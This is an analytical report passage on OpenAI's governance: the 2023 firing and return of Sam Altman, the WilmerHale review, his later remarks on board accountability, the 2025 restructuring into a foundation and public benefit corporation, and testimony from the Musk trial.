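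WIRED reported that Brockman wanted D'Angelo removed or partly recused as well. That gives the theory a little support, but Quora's competing chatbot was a reasonable basis for at least a recusal. Whatever Altman and Brockman intended, the outside directors had reason to worry that they would soon lose the power to check Altman.

In March 2024, when the WilmerHale review ended, Altman expressed regret about how he had treated a former director, almost certainly Toner, during their quarrel. He did not say that he had lied to the other directors about her.

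### The WilmerHale review

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the firing and the removal of both men as directors. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the 2023 board. OpenAI published only a short summary of what they found.

WilmerHale's findings partly support each side. It concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors fired Altman for the reason they gave. This counts against the doubts he expressed in court two years later. But the finding concerns what the directors believed, and OpenAI's summary does not address whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had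 been within their rights to fire him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". That falls well short of clearing him, since a chief executive's conduct can be bad without requiring dismissal.

Altman's testimony about a "breakdown of trust" closely follows the language of the summary, in which WilmerHale found a "breakdown in trust" between him and the board. He left out WilmerHale's finding that the directors had stated their reasons accurately.

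Brockman was blunter. "The board's actions felt wrong to me," he testified, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom notes. "Wrongly conceived, wrongly executed." WilmerHale's findings largely support him on the execution, as does Sutskever's admission that the process was rushed, but the findings do not support his claim that the board's actions were wrongly conceived. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

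Brockman also had personal reasons to dislike the decision. Taylor said that trust had broken down between the board and "Sam and Greg", although the published findings mention only Altman. Sutskever had written a separate memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. McCauley testified that after the firing the directors heard secondhand reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". If the reports were accurate, Brockman was much less restrained in private than in the timeline post, where he made no claim about anyone's motives.

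The lack of a full report has itself caused a dispute. In the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow pointed out that WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages, while its findings on OpenAI were delivered only in oral briefings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received those briefings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage Zvi quotes. The new directors must know whether they were briefed, so one side is probably wrong about the facts. But the accuser is anonymous, and Altman spoke only of what he believed, so he could be mistaken without lying. Some directors told the magazine that continuing questions about the review might lead to another investigation.

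The jury in the Musk trial unanimously rejected Musk's case under the statute of limitations, according to a news item carried alongside Feedbagel's *Elon Musk's combative cross-examination undermines his court testimony*. The jury therefore did not decide why the directors fired Altman or whether they were right to.

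## What did Altman conclude about how OpenAI should be governed?

Five months before the firing, Altman cited the board's power over him as a safeguard. He was speaking at the Bloomberg Tech Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023, where he also said that owning no equity in OpenAI didn't bother him (Robison, 2023). Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes his answer on whether the world should trust him: "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." He pointed out that he had no super-voting shares, which give a founder more votes than his stake would, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine also quotes him as saying that the board would over time need "to be democratised to include all of humanity".

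In November 2023 the board used its power to fire Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving.

Altman still defended the principle at Davos two months later. Pringle reported him as saying, "The board did have all of the power there." But he now wanted the body that oversees him to have "some accountability too", and called this "a clear issue with what happened". (Fortune printed the first half of the remark as "an entity that confides", probably a mishearing of "can fire".) Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, interjected that pressure from employees had brought him back. If both were right, the board lost much of its power in the four days after it fired him.

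### What he thought was wrong

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Fridman asked Altman whether the board had had too much power. Altman replied that boards are supposed to have a lot of power, and that the problem was who could check them. Directors of an ordinary company usually answer to its shareholders, but a nonprofit has none, so unless someone writes other rules, its directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He said OpenAI should perhaps have thought about this more.

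Altman was overstating a little. Directors of a nonprofit have a legal duty to its mission, which state attorneys general can enforce. But nobody outside the board had to approve the firing, and enforcement is a remedy for breaking the law, not for the poor judgment Altman complained of.

Altman also complained that the board had shrunk and lacked experience. But a larger, more experienced board can be just as unaccountable, so changing the directors would not fix the first problem.

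### What he proposed

Altman wanted to recruit board members in "slates", or groups chosen together, an approach he credited to Bret Taylor. He said an executive has to do one job well, while a board's members must together cover all of governance. He wanted members who knew nonprofits, had run companies, or had legal and governance expertise. He also wanted some technical experts, but thought it would be a mistake to consider only technical understanding, because the board would also have to judge how AI affects people's lives.

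He also wanted experienced directors. When he hires for some jobs, he ignores a person's track record and looks only at their "slope", or how fast they are improving, but for directors he cares much more about the "Y-intercept", by which he meant what they have already done.

OpenAI seems to have followed this advice. The directors listed on OpenAI's *Our structure* include a retired general, Paul Nakasone; a computer scientist, Zico Kolter; and a former head of the Gates Foundation, Sue Desmond-Hellmann. The list also includes Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman, but not Summers or Brockman.

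Altman was much vaguer about accountability. He told Fridman he would like the board to "answer to the world as a whole, as much as that's a practical thing". He did not say who would speak for the world, or whether they could remove a director. At Davos he had postponed the question of structure until OpenAI had a full board, promising to "look at it from all angles". He also gave no procedure when he spoke in 2023 about democratising the board.

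Later in the Fridman interview, Altman said that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to put "rules of the road" in place. This was the closest he came to proposing a mechanism for public accountability. Regulation could limit what OpenAI does, but it would not make the directors answer to the public for whom they hire or fire. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that he published a long post in June 2026 arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, but wide access to AI would not give the public a say over the board either.

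### Could the board really fire him?

Near the end of the interview, Fridman asked Altman whether he would trust himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman said he still believed that no one person, including himself, should have total control over OpenAI or over AGI. He added that the board had the legal right to fire him, but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he also considered a governance failure.

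Altman said he did not fight the board's decision at first, although he thought it was a really bad one, but later "clearly did fight it". He said he could defend the specifics and that most people would agree with him, but he did not go into them. He admitted that the episode made it harder "to look you in the eye" and say that the board could just fire him. He added that he had never wanted super-voting control over OpenAI and still didn't.

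This takes back much of the assurance he gave in June 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with what he had told Fridman an hour and a half earlier. The board that answered to nobody could not enforce its most important decision, because the staff and investors would not accept it. OpenAI needs an outside check on its directors if the main problem is that they answer to nobody, but if it is that they cannot remove the chief executive, they need more independence from him and from the people whose money depends on the company. Altman's remedies barely address the second problem.

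Money was certainly part of why employees wanted Altman back. At Davos he said that a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many employees was most of their wealth. He meant this as proof of their devotion, but their equity also gave them a strong reason to want the firing undone once the company seemed likely to break up without him.

Musk's lawyers played the clip to the jury in May 2026. Luciano-Adams wrote that Altman appeared to acknowledge in it that he had de facto control over the nonprofit's board. That reads too much into his words, since he conceded only that his removal had not lasted. When William Savitt, a lawyer for Altman's side, questioned him again, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. This is accurate but incomplete, because the directors rehired him while nearly all of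 OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave.

### His conditions and the new directors

Altman would not return to the same board. He told Fridman he had needed new directors because he did not think he could work with the old ones "in the same configuration". The Mendocino Voice reported that he told the jury one key condition was replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He did not get this in full because D'Angelo stayed, but he told Fridman he was grateful for that.

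Altman said he and OpenAI's executives had very little time to agree with the outgoing directors on two new ones. "You do that on the battlefield," he said, where there was no time for a rigorous process. The old directors suggested Summers. Altman thought he had suggested Taylor before that weekend, but Taylor had been too busy and had not wanted the job. In court, Molo pressed Altman about vetting the new board with the approval of Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which Musk was also suing. Nadella had disputed Musk's allegations about Microsoft's role the day before.

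The obvious objection is that a chief executive should not help choose the directors who can dismiss him, because they may feel they owe him their seats. Later directors would also know what happened to the last ones who tried to remove him. Altman's phrase "would work with me" does little to ease this worry, although he may have meant only directors who were willing to have him back.

Altman answers that there was an emergency. "My company very nearly got destroyed," he told Fridman. Murati, who has questioned his honesty in testimony, agrees that the company was in danger. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技.

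The emergency is a good excuse for the rushed process, but a weaker one for Altman's part in it. OpenAI was in danger largely because its staff were threatening to follow him out, so the worse things got, the more he could demand. The effects have also outlasted the crisis, since Taylor still chaired the board in September 2026. But Altman did not handpick the new board. He and the old directors each had more or less a veto, the old directors proposed one of its three members, and another member had voted to fire him.

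In *OpenAI #10*, Zvi called the passage in *Reflections* about the firing about as good a statement as one could expect from Altman, but strongly disagreed that OpenAI ended up with a stronger system of governance.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have kept only the powers of a minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan. The plan would have dealt with the problem Altman described to Fridman in the conventional way, by making the directors answer to shareholders, but it would also have moved OpenAI further from a board that answers to the world.

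OpenAI completed a different version on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as returns. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news site, announced that the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and that it can also remove them. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace them "at any time".

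The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has no clause on removing the chief executive. That decision belongs to the board, as Molo pointed out at the trial. If the Foundation's directors wanted Altman out and the Group's board refused, they would first have to replace enough of its members, whereas in 2023 it took only four directors' signatures to remove him.

At present the two boards are unlikely to disagree, because every Foundation director except Kolter also sits on the Group's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". Not For Private Gain argues that if directors who serve on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to remove them means almost nothing.

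OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not named one by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors it added in July, joined both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

Investors now have a formal role as well, because shareholders can remove a Group director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If votes follow those stakes, the others could remove a director without the Foundation's support only if about nine-tenths of their shares were voted for removal. That is a high bar, but the staff were more united than that in November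 2023. Directors who fired a popular chief executive today could lose their seats in a shareholder vote, without anyone threatening to resign.

The attorneys general also required some outside accountability as a condition of not opposing the restructuring. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general's office twice a year, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to any change that would end its sole right to appoint the Group's directors. These terms are probably the closest OpenAI has come to a board that answers to the world, though they work through state officials.

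A stock market listing could change the balance again. OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for one but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation would keep its power to appoint and remove directors after a listing.

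Musk's lawsuit sought to remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The judge adopted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

During the trial, Molo pointed out that Altman sits on the board that decides who is chief executive. "Do you think you'd ever fire yourself?" he asked. The Daily Journal reported that Altman answered, "I have no current plans to do so." The Mendocino Voice reported that he resisted the question for a while, then said he had "no present intent" of doing so.

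Altman's own seat on the board does little to stop the other directors from firing him. He was a director in 2023 too, and the four directors made their decision without him. Molo's line was good for a cross-examination, but it would have been more useful to ask whether the other directors could fire Altman and have the decision last. Altman had found that hard to promise Fridman two years earlier.
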